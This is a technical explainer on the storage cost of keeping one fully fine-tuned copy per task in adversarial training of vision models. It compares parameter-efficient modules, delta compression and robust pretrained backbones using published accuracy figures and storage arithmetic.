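# The cost of one full model copy per task in adversarial training, and the parameter-efficient alternatives

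## Why adversarial training produces one full model per task

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to resist inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. The model trains on such inputs, paired with their correct labels, until it classifies more of them correctly. Most practitioners start with a large model already trained on a broad collection of data and adapt it to each task. When they want the result to be robust, they usually run adversarial training during that adaptation and update every weight (the numbers the model has learned). Each task therefore ends up with its own complete model to store and load. Parameter-efficient methods instead keep one shared model and store a small set of trained values per task.

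### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the perturbation that most increased the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

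In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why such a small change can be enough. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker shifts each of n values by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifts too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, all in a single step. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range,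 this attack made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. Training on such images reduced the figure to 17.9%.

An attacker free to change anything could replace the whole picture, so studies limit the size of the perturbation. Most of the image work on this subject uses a limit of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. This is written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ 8/255, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the size of its largest entry. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that 4/255 is a common choice for the larger photographs in ImageNet. A model that withstands changes within such a limit may still fail on larger changes or on other kinds, such as rotations.

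### The training objective and one step of it

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. They put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

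Here x is an image with label y from the data D, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating a small version of the gradient-sign step:

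$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel value past the limit back to it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, one training step in the setting of Mądry and colleagues works as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift every pixel value by a random amount of at most 8 levels.
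2. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move each pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back to within 8 levels of the original. Do this seven times.
3. Holding the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the true labels, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

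Seven moves of 2 levels could carry a pixel 14 levels away, so the projection does real work. Each gradient needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back. A single weight update therefore takes eight such pairs of passes where ordinary training takes one, and this multiplication is the expense behind everything that follows. (The third step also rests on an assumption, that improving the weights against one approximate worst case improves them against the true one. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, guarantees it under conditions that these networks do not quite meet. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss did fall steadily during training.)

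Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Adversarial training gave the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against the twenty-step PGD-20. The weights were identical in both tests, so the drop came from the stronger attack. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation, and it means little unless the attack is named. Later studies usually also test against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

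### Pretrained models, their parts, and small task modules

Pretraining is the first, broad round of training, typically on more than a million images. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round on data from one task, often called the downstream task. Most of the image studies fine-tune a vision transformer, or ViT, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The parameter-efficient methods differ mainly in which part of the ViT they modify.

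The *patch embedding* cuts an image into square patches and multiplies each by a trained matrix to give a vector, which has 768 numbers in the common ViT-B model. With the 4-by-4 patches that Mo and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, an image becomes 64 vectors. The model adds information about each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front. The sequence then passes through 12 layers, each made of two blocks. The *attention* block mixes information between patches. It computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, then blends the values according to how well the queries and keys match. The *feed-forward block* (often called the MLP) then processes each vector separately, using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Each block is preceded by a *layer normalisation*, which brings a vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies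 a trained scale and offset. After the last layer, the *classification head* turns the final state of the classification token into one score per class.

ViT-B has 86 million weights, nearly all of them in the attention and feed-forward matrices. The layer normalisations have about 40,000, and a head for ten classes has fewer than 8,000.

Both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning replace the head, because a new task brings new classes. Full fine-tuning also changes the rest of the model, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small part. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for parameter-efficient methods, defines them as keeping the pretrained parameters Θ frozen and optimising only a set Φ, which may consist of newly added parameters or a subset of Θ. The frozen model is then a backbone shared across tasks, and the parameters trained for each task are that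 task's module.

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, built an early version for text models. They inserted small networks, called adapters, into every layer, with starting values that left the pretrained model's behaviour almost unchanged. For each task they trained only the adapters, the layer normalisation values and the head. On GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks, adapters averaged 80.0 points against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while adding weights equal to 3.6% of the model per task. Because the shared weights stay fixed, training on a new task cannot reduce performance on earlier ones.

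None of that work involved an attacker, but the idea carries over to the min-max objective. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) splits the parameters into a frozen set and a tunable set, and takes the outer minimum over the tunable set alone. The inner maximum is unchanged, so the attack still goes through the complete model, including both the backbone and the module.

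### How the full copy arises

The chain begins with the cost of those extra passes. They are bearable for 50,000 small training images and much less so at the scale of pretraining. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, give this as the reason why vision transformers generally come out of pretraining with no defence, and why the defence arrives only at fine-tuning. Vision-language models, which match images with written descriptions, are in the same position: *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes adversarial training from scratch as too expensive for them, so researchers fine-tune on one downstream dataset. (Robust pretraining does exist, and it changes what a small module can achieve.)

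Starting from an ordinary pretrained model saves money and also makes the resulting model more robust. When Mo and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights, its robust accuracy was only about 30% even on the training images. Using ordinary ImageNet pretraining instead raised robustness by about 20 percentage points. Their recipe, which later studies follow closely, is ordinary pretraining followed by 40 passes over the task's data with PGD-10 attacks, updating the whole network.

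But an ordinary model starts that second round with no robustness. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FullLoRA* for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, then measured how much robustness adversarial training recovers when it can change only one part of the model.

| Part that adversarial training updates | Weights updated | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 98.65% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
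| Patch embedding | 0.04 million | 41.14% | 19.91% | 15.13% |
| Layer normalisation | 0.04 million | 35.64% | 23.58% | 20.97% |
| Everything | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 52.85% | 48.26% |

A robust accuracy of zero means that the attacker finds a successful perturbation for every image, whereas random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. The two narrow updates recover less than half of the robustness that the full update recovers, and they severely reduce clean accuracy.

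Training the head alone does even worse. When Hua and colleagues tried it on ordinary pretrained models, robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. This is probably because a head can only reweight the features it receives. If a permitted perturbation has pushed those features into the region of another class, reweighting won't bring them back, and the layers that compute the features have to change. Of the six fine-tuning methods Hua and colleagues compared, updating all the parameters always gave the best robustness when starting from an ordinary model. With such a model, none of the parameter-efficient methods got above 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256.

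Separate copies for each task are a nuisance in both ordinary fine-tuning and adversarial training. Houlsby and colleagues raised the problem in 2019 for ordinary fine-tuning, and found that training a small module instead of the full model lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. But someone who needs robustness and starts from an ordinary model has a real reason to update the full model.

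The full update may not be necessary. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, observe that most methods still change every parameter, including methods that generate the attack faster. They added up the gradients that each weight of a ViT-B received during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in the finished model cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. The zeroing experiment is the weaker evidence, because zeroing the high-gradient weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, which shows that they matter to the model generally. It also tests which weights a trained model depends on, and a model can depend on a weight that didn't need to change. The concentration of the gradients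 is a better reason to suspect that researchers update every parameter partly out of habit.

Adversarial training that updates every weight produces a model that fits only one task. If two copies of a pretrained model are adversarially fine-tuned, one on traffic signs and the other on skin lesions, almost all of their weights will differ. The lesion head was trained on the features of its own network, so it cannot simply be moved to the traffic-sign network. Training the traffic-sign model further on lesions would give a single network, but networks tend to forget earlier tasks when they are trained on later ones. Storing only the difference from the pretrained weights does not help by itself, because when almost every weight has changed, the difference takes up about as much space as the model.

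Eskandar and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) write that existing defences "require storing a copy of the entire model" for each task. They give the hypothetical example of a model that serves a hundred downstream tasks, for which the traditional approach would mean that "we would have to save and load a hundred fully fine-tuned copies". Their experiments cover three image datasets, one at a time, and mostly use a ViT-B, which is far smaller than the models with billions of parameters that their abstract refers to. Regardless of the experiments, storing a full copy for each of N tasks takes N times the parameters of the pretrained model.

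A user with a single task needs only one model copy, and a small module would only add to the storage, since the backbone has to be stored anyway. Several tasks can also share one model, with a common body and a head for each task, if it is trained adversarially on all of them together. As Houlsby and colleagues point out for multi-task training in general, this requires having the data for every task at the same time. A cloud service whose customers bring their tasks one after another does not have it, and would have to repeat adversarial training on the old and new tasks whenever one arrived. Vision-language models offer a partial solution, because they take class names as text and so need no new head. Researchers fine-tune them adversarially on one dataset in the hope that the robustness will extend to classes not seen in that training, in which case one altered copy could serve many tasks.

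## Counting the storage and memory that separate copies need

Four quantities decide how much a shared backbone saves. Let N be the number of tasks, P the number of weights in the backbone, p the number of trained values in one task module, and b the bytes that each value occupies (4 for a 32-bit number, 2 for a 16-bit one). Separate copies take NPb bytes. One backbone with N modules takes Pb + Npb. Dividing the first by the second gives the saving:

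$$\frac{NPb}{Pb+Npb}=\frac{N}{1+Np/P}$$

The b cancels, so numerical precision doesn't affect the ratio, provided that the backbone and modules use the same precision. With few tasks, Np/P is tiny and the saving is close to N. As the number of tasks grows, the modules eventually take up nearly all the space, and the saving approaches its upper limit, P/p. When N equals P/p, the modules together take as much space as the backbone, and the saving is half that limit.

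The count p has to include every value stored separately for each task, because parts that seem small can make up most of the total. The prefix modules that Eskandar and colleagues train for ViT-B hold 820,000 values. The retrained patch embedding accounts for about 590,000 of these, based on the difference between their runs with and without it, so the prefixes themselves are the smaller part. p also includes the head, which for a thousand classes on ViT-B needs about 770,000 values, nearly as many as the whole prefix module.

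### A hundred tasks on ViT-B

The storage figures below are for the hypothetical service with a hundred tasks. They are calculated from ViT-B's 86 million weights and the published module sizes, using 32-bit numbers and a billion bytes per gigabyte. Yuan and colleagues' low-rank module represents changes to the backbone's matrices as products of thin matrices.

| Stored for each task | Values per task | Space per task | Total for 100 tasks | Saving | Ceiling P/p |
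|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 86 million | 344 MB | 34.4 GB | – | – |
| Low-rank module | 4.85 million | 19.4 MB | 2.3 GB | 15 times | 18 |
| Prefix module | 0.82 million | 3.3 MB | 0.67 GB | 51 times | 105 |

With a hundred tasks, the proportional saving from the low-rank module is already close to its maximum, so a thousand tasks would increase it only slightly. The saving from the prefix module is only about half its maximum at a hundred tasks.

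The two savings come with different losses in robust accuracy. Eskandar and colleagues trained prefix modules with two versions of their method, ADAPT. On CIFAR-10, the version with the higher clean accuracy had 38.3% robust accuracy against a ten-step attack that took the prefixes into account, compared with 53.4% for full adversarial fine-tuning, so the 51-fold saving came with a loss of about 15 points. The low-rank module came within about 1.5 points of full fine-tuning in its own study.

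Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of their module, which makes it possible to compare how much storage different levels of robustness require. The rank in the next table is the width of the thin matrices, and the accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Module | Values per task | Total for 100 tasks (arithmetic) | Saving | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 1.27 million | 0.85 GB | 40 times | 45.10% |
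| Rank 16 | 2.46 million | 1.3 GB | 26 times | 45.82% |
| Rank 32 | 4.85 million | 2.3 GB | 15 times | 46.94% |
| Rank 64 | 9.62 million | 4.2 GB | 8 times | 47.12% |
| Full copy | 85.15 million | 34 GB | – | 48.26% |

Going from rank 8 to rank 32 takes 1.4 GB more across the hundred tasks and adds 1.8 points. Going from rank 64 to full copies takes about 30 GB more and adds 1.1 points. The step from rank 32 to rank 64 adds 0.18 points, which may not be a real improvement, since five repeats of the rank-32 run had a standard deviation of 0.09.

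The ceiling also varies with the backbone. By the same study's counts, it is about 17.6 for ViT-B, 14.6 for the smaller ViT-S and 13.8 for Swin-B, a transformer about the size of ViT-B with a different layout. A saving measured on one architecture is therefore only a rough guide to the saving on another.

### Larger models, and the difference between disk and memory

ViT-B is tiny by current standards, and the storage and memory needed for full copies grow in proportion to P. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) compares its robust classifiers with an earlier record holder on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 267 million weights. Eskandar and colleagues mention a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. For language models, *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives file sizes for the open-weight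 Llama 2 family from 2023. The hundred-copy totals are again simple multiplication.

| Model | Bytes per weight | One copy | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4 | 0.34 GB | 34 GB |
| Convolutional network, 267 million weights | 4 | 1.1 GB | 107 GB |
| Llama 2-7B | 2 | 13.5 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Vision transformer, 22 billion weights | 4 | 88 GB | 8.8 TB |
| Llama 2-70B | 2 | 138 GB | 13.8 TB |

If a module for the 22-billion-weight transformer needed 1% as many weights as the model itself, as the prefix module does on ViT-B, a hundred tasks would take 176 GB, about a fiftieth of the storage for full copies. The 1% is an assumption, because Eskandar and colleagues tested no backbone larger than ViT-L, the next size up from ViT-B, and a module large enough for one backbone may be too small or needlessly large for another.

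Disk space is the smaller problem. An ordinary laptop can hold the 34 GB that a hundred ViT-B copies need, and a company that serves a hundred customers won't notice the cost. But to run a model, the accelerator (usually a GPU) needs the weights in its own memory, which is much scarcer. Liu and colleagues ran their speed tests on one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB. All hundred ViT-B copies would fit on such a card, with room left for intermediate results, but only five copies of Llama 2-7B would fit, at 13.48 GB each. When Liu and colleagues served many fine-tuned versions of Llama 2-7B at once, separate copies exhausted the memory as the number of versions grew.

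An operator who runs out of accelerator memory has to buy more accelerators or swap models in and out as requests arrive. Each swap adds a delay roughly proportional to the number of bytes moved, so how often requests switch between tasks matters as much as the number of tasks. A hospital that runs one classifier in the morning and another in the afternoon swaps once a day, while a public service whose requests alternate between customers may swap for almost every request. With a shared backbone, a swap moves only the module, which is 3.3 MB for the prefix module on ViT-B, compared with 344 MB for the full model. Sharing the backbone doesn't shorten the computation, because every input still passes through all of it.

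Storage matters little for small collections of tasks. Five tasks on ViT-B take 1.7 GB as full copies and 0.36 GB with prefix modules, and saving 1.4 GB of disk is not a good reason to give up 15 points of robustness for someone who cares about it. But ten thousand customers with a ViT-B each would need 3.4 TB of full copies, far beyond one accelerator's memory, while a backbone and ten thousand prefix modules would need about 33 GB.

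### Robust models gain from size

Separate copies of small models would need less storage and memory, but robustness seems to need larger models. In 2019, Ye, Xu and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* that adversarial training needs a network of considerably larger capacity than ordinary training does. A small network trained from scratch reached neither good robustness nor good clean accuracy, even when it started with weights inherited from a large one. Pruning a large network during adversarial training worked better.

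Bartoldson and colleagues put numbers on the relationship. They adversarially trained convolutional networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which came from generative models, and fitted a curve to the results. For images of a fixed quality it has the form

$$L=\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where L is a loss, measured on the test images, that mixes performance on clean and attacked versions, P is again the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither touches E. For a given amount of computation, the best split raises P and D at roughly the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for a model about three times as large. Following these fits, they trained a network to 73.71% robust accuracy under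 AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record.

The same study also shows that extra weights can be wasted. A network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, beating the 70.69% of the earlier record holder, which had 267 million. Both used the same amount of computation, but the smaller network was trained on more images, and the older one was too large for the data it had seen. According to the fits, halving a model from its most efficient size raises the computation needed for the same loss by only about 10%. For someone who must store many full copies, training slightly longer on each task could therefore nearly halve the disk space and memory needed. However, the extra training requires new labelled images, and few downstream tasks come with a generator that can produce millions of them.

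Increasing model size also has a limit, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or thousands of years on 25,000 current GPUs. Accuracy levels off partly because the attack sometimes turns a picture into another class or into nothing recognisable. When three of the researchers looked at the attacked images that fooled their best model, they also misclassified many of them. They estimate human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%.

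Results from the largest adversarially trained image models also suggest that larger models are more robust. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with one billion weights on more than a billion images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, a record at the time. Both the model and the dataset were larger than before, so the record alone can't separate their effects. An unofficial copy of the paper's project page lists 69.8% for a smaller model trained with the same data and schedule, which would attribute 1.2 points to size. At 32 bits per weight, each copy of the larger model takes 4 GB.

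Without adversarial training, making a model larger is a poor defence. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on image models falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in weights, but that average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which use the model's gradients. PGD-20, which does use them, reduced the ordinarily trained ViT-B's accuracy to zero. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that greater size alone did not guarantee robustness. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation for the same gain, and they were often more robust to a kind of attack absent from training.

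The models above were each trained for one purpose. For fine-tuned transformers, the best comparison is from Yuan and colleagues, who adversarially fine-tuned every weight of two sizes of ViT on CIFAR-10. ViT-S, with 47 million weights by their count, reached 46.22% accuracy under AutoAttack, and ViT-B, with 85 million, reached 48.26%. Swin-B has slightly more weights than ViT-B but reached only 46.57%, so architecture can matter as much as size.

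Those two points between ViT-S and ViT-B require very different amounts of storage depending on how the models are stored. With separate copies, the larger model adds 151 MB per task, or 15 GB for a hundred tasks. With a shared backbone, it adds 151 MB once, plus about 0.64 GB because the hundred low-rank modules also grow a little. ViT-B with a low-rank module averaged 46.97%, slightly above the fully fine-tuned ViT-S, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher. A hundred tasks would take 2.3 GB with the shared ViT-B and 18.9 GB with full copies of ViT-S. On this evidence, someone with many tasks and a fixed storage budget does better to share a large backbone than to keep full copies of a small one. The comparison covers a single dataset and the robust margin is under a point, but the storage savings would favor the shared backbone even if robustness were equal.

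### Compressing the difference instead

Full fine-tuning is possible without storing full copies. Every fine-tuned model equals its pretrained base plus a difference, Δ = W<sub>fine</sub> − W<sub>base</sub> for each weight matrix. Storing this difference exactly takes as much space as storing the model. But fine-tuning usually adds far less information than pretraining, which suggests that a rough approximation of the difference might be enough.

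BitDelta, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps only one bit per entry. It replaces each difference with

$$\hat{\Delta}=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta),\qquad \alpha=\text{the average of }|\Delta_{ij}|$$

so that every weight in a matrix moves up or down by the same amount α. A short calibration then adjusts the α of each matrix until the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned one as closely as possible. It uses 800 short pieces of generic text and takes about ten minutes for a model of 70 billion weights.

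With 16-bit weights, N separate models of P parameters each take 16NP bits, while one base model and N one-bit differences take (16 + N)P. This reduces storage by a factor of 16N/(16 + N), which is 13.8 for a hundred models and always below 16. The actual saving is somewhat smaller because BitDelta doesn't compress the layers that translate between words and vectors. The difference for Llama 2-7B took 1.24 GB, about an eleventh of the model's 13.48 GB. For Llama 2-70B it took 8.95 GB, about a fifteenth of the model's 137.95 GB.

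Compression kept most of the gain from fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base Llama 2-7B scored 13.6, its chat version 22.7 and the compressed chat version 20.2. The loss was smaller on most other models and tests. Liu and colleagues also tried to approximate the finished weight difference with low-rank matrices that took the same memory, but the score fell to 11.8, below the base model's. So the success of low-rank modules doesn't mean that a finished full copy can be compressed into one. A low-rank module is optimized within the low-rank restriction from the start, while full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many directions, as it did here.

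If the method worked as well on adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B copies, each task would need about 10.8 MB and a hundred would need 1.4 GB, which is between the storage needs of the prefix and low-rank modules above. It is unknown whether it would, because Liu and colleagues measured the task scores of chat models, not robust accuracy. Published tests of one-bit differences on adversarially trained models are hard to find and may not exist.

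In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied BitDelta to language models that an attacker had fine-tuned to misbehave. For the chat version of Llama 2-7B, compression reduced the damage to the model's safety training by up to 66%, while its usefulness fell by less than 10%. They present this as a benefit, which it is for a company that lets strangers fine-tune its models, but it also means that compression can erase much of what fine-tuning taught while ordinary scores barely change. If fine-tuning had taught the model to resist perturbations, the same kind of erasure would be a loss, and clean accuracy might not reveal it.

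*DP-Net* (2020) describes reducing the weights of an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits to two bits each. Rounding them directly lowered accuracy by 0.36 points on clean images and 5.86 points on attacked ones. Training the network so that its weights clustered around a few values avoided nearly all of this loss.

The length of the difference may matter as well as its direction. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that steer a robot from camera images. They averaged the differences that adversarial fine-tuning had produced on two sets of tasks, then added the average to models for two other sets. With disruptive patches in view of both cameras, the robots completed 76.6% and 62.0% of their tasks. The average was shorter than the original differences because they partly cancelled. Multiplying it by 1.35 to restore its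 length raised success to 95.4% and 79.4%, and a gain of similar size remained when the attacker designed new patches against the altered models. Compared with the unscaled average, discarding about half of the parameter groups raised success to 80.8% on one set of tasks but lowered it to 58.2% on the other.

Those experiments were meant to reuse a defence rather than save space, but they are relevant to BitDelta because rounding to one bit also shortens the difference. With α set to the average size of the entries, a difference whose entries follow a bell curve keeps only about 80% of its length. Calibration can correct this, but calibrating on ordinary inputs won't necessarily restore whatever protects the model under attack. The obvious alternative is to calibrate on adversarial images. The result would be easy to test, since the compressed model is still an ordinary network and an attacker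 can compute its gradients in the usual way.

The remaining option is to compress each full copy separately and store no shared base. *DP-Net* reports robust networks compressed 14 and 16 times with negligible loss, and *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that models compressed and then adversarially fine-tuned were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Sixteenfold compression would reduce the hundred ViT-B copies to 2.2 GB, about the same as the low-rank modules. But *DP-Net* used small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, so sixteenfold compression is only a target for a vision transformer.

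## Choosing the shared pretrained model

Tasks that share a backbone must all use the same pretrained model, whereas full copies let each task start from whichever model suits it best. Changing the backbone later would mean retraining every module, because each module is fitted to the features of one particular backbone. The choice also limits how robust the modules can become, because they have to correct the effects of a perturbation on the frozen network's features with only a few per cent as many weights as full fine-tuning could use.

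The main choice is between an ordinary backbone and one with robust pretraining, meaning its developers used adversarial training during pretraining.

### Ordinary and robust backbones compared

Hua and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took ViT-B and Swin-B, each in a version with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and a version with robust ImageNet pretraining. The robust versions had trained against three-step PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255. Hua and colleagues then ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, using seven-step attacks with a limit of 8/255, and tested the results against ten-step attacks with the same limit. They compared full fine-tuning with five parameter-efficient methods:

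- *Adapters* sit after the feed-forward block of every layer in this study.
- *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Hua and colleagues applied it only to the query and value matrices, with a rank of 16.
- *Bias tuning* updates only the constants that the layers add to their outputs.
- *Visual prompt tuning* feeds extra trained vectors into every layer, ten per layer in this study.
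- *Linear probing* trains the head alone. The other methods train a head too.

For ViT-B, the robust accuracies were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech256, ordinary backbone | Caltech256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 46.51% |
| LoRA | 47.68% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 45.16% |
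| Bias tuning | 31.19% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 47.19% |
| Prompt tuning | 31.40% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 46.79% |
| Head only | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |

With the ordinary backbone, full fine-tuning has the advantage noted earlier. On Swin-B, it reached 34.77% on Caltech256, compared with 18.36% for the best parameter-efficient method.

Robust pretraining raised every figure in the table and put LoRA ahead of full fine-tuning, with average robust accuracy over the two datasets of 50.72% against 44.15%. The gaps were much smaller on Swin-B, where prompt tuning averaged 55.23%, full fine-tuning 54.13% and LoRA 53.57%. A small module on a robust backbone can therefore be expected to match full fine-tuning, and on some architectures it does considerably better. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.42% to 90.03% for LoRA on CIFAR-10 and from 52.82% to 71.01% for full fine-tuning on Caltech256.

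A larger ordinary pretraining set did not have the same effect. Hua and colleagues also tried the image encoder of CLIP, a vision-language model pretrained on about two billion captioned images. Full fine-tuning gave 45.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256, both lower than with the ordinary ImageNet model. None of the parameter-efficient methods exceeded 7% on Caltech256.

### Robustness that survives fine-tuning

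Training the head alone gave the best result on Caltech256 and the worst on CIFAR-10. To find out why, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the robust backbones again, this time on unaltered images only, so any robustness left must have come from pretraining. These are the robust accuracies for Swin-B on Caltech256.

| Method | After ordinary fine-tuning | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.16% | 49.13% |
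| LoRA | 1.49% | 50.25% |
| Prompt tuning | 11.50% | 53.07% |
| Head only | 47.10% | 54.47% |

Full fine-tuning overwrote the robust features, so adversarial training had to rebuild the robustness from the task's own images, of which Caltech256 offers only 57 per class. Training the head left the features as they were and kept most of their robustness, even with no attack during training. (Some of the defences that several tasks share depend on this.)

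But keeping the features helps only if they suit the task. On Caltech256, a head trained on unaltered images with the robust ViT-B had 82.85% clean accuracy, slightly above the 80.02% of ordinary full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 it had 89.57%, compared with 97.58%. Hua and colleagues turned this into a test. They computed how far the head-only model is ahead of or behind full fine-tuning,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of head only}-\text{accuracy of full fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of full fine-tuning}}$$

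once with clean accuracies after ordinary training and once with robust accuracies after adversarial training. For ViT-B the clean ratio is +3.5% on Caltech256 and −8.2% on CIFAR-10, and the robust ratio is +31% and −31%. Over 51 trained models and five datasets, the two ratios had a correlation of 0.896. That figure overstates the evidence, since each model enters many of the pairs and there are only five datasets. The test is still useful, because ordinary training is several times cheaper than adversarial training and gives a fair idea of whether the head will be enough.

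The perturbation limit used in pretraining also matters. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds, the head-only Swin-B scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while adapters scored 68.5%. At 8/255, the head-only Swin-B scored 30.9% and adapters scored 36.3%. The backbone had trained only against attacks of up to 4/255, and a new head cannot extend that protection by much.

Robustness also changes during ordinary fine-tuning, so it matters when training stops. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods and tested them repeatedly during training, as often as every 50 weight updates at the start. On Caltech256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 updates, while robust accuracy rose to about 25% near update 400 and then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to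 the model relying more on features that predict the class well but break under small perturbations. Part of the initial rise is unavoidable, because a model cannot classify an attacked image correctly before it has learned the classes.

The methods differed in how much robustness they lost for a given clean accuracy. Bias tuning had the best balance on the two CIFAR datasets, while Compacter, a compressed adapter, had the best balance on Caltech256 and the bird and dog datasets. Training the head alone did poorly, but this does not necessarily contradict Hua and colleagues, because Li and colleagues started from an ordinary ViT-B, which had no trained robustness for the head to preserve. Their attack limit was also only 1/255, and they left robust backbones to future work. The study gives anyone planning ordinary fine-tuning on a robust backbone a good reason to save and test intermediate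 versions of the model, but its curves may not carry over.

### Starting from a trained head

A new head starts with random values, and the large early corrections that it causes can damage robust features before the head has learned anything useful. Robust Linear Initialization, the method that Hua and colleagues propose, trains the head first:

1. Take a robust backbone, freeze it and attach a head with random values.
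2. Train only the head, with adversarial training on the task's images.
3. Keep that head and add the task module, set so that it initially changes nothing.
4. Run adversarial training again with the chosen method, either full fine-tuning or a module plus the head. The best learning rate is usually lower than with a random head.

(For step 3, Hua and colleagues write that they set both LoRA matrices to zero. Taken literally, this would prevent the module from learning, because the gradient of each matrix is multiplied by the other. Setting one of them to zero is enough.)

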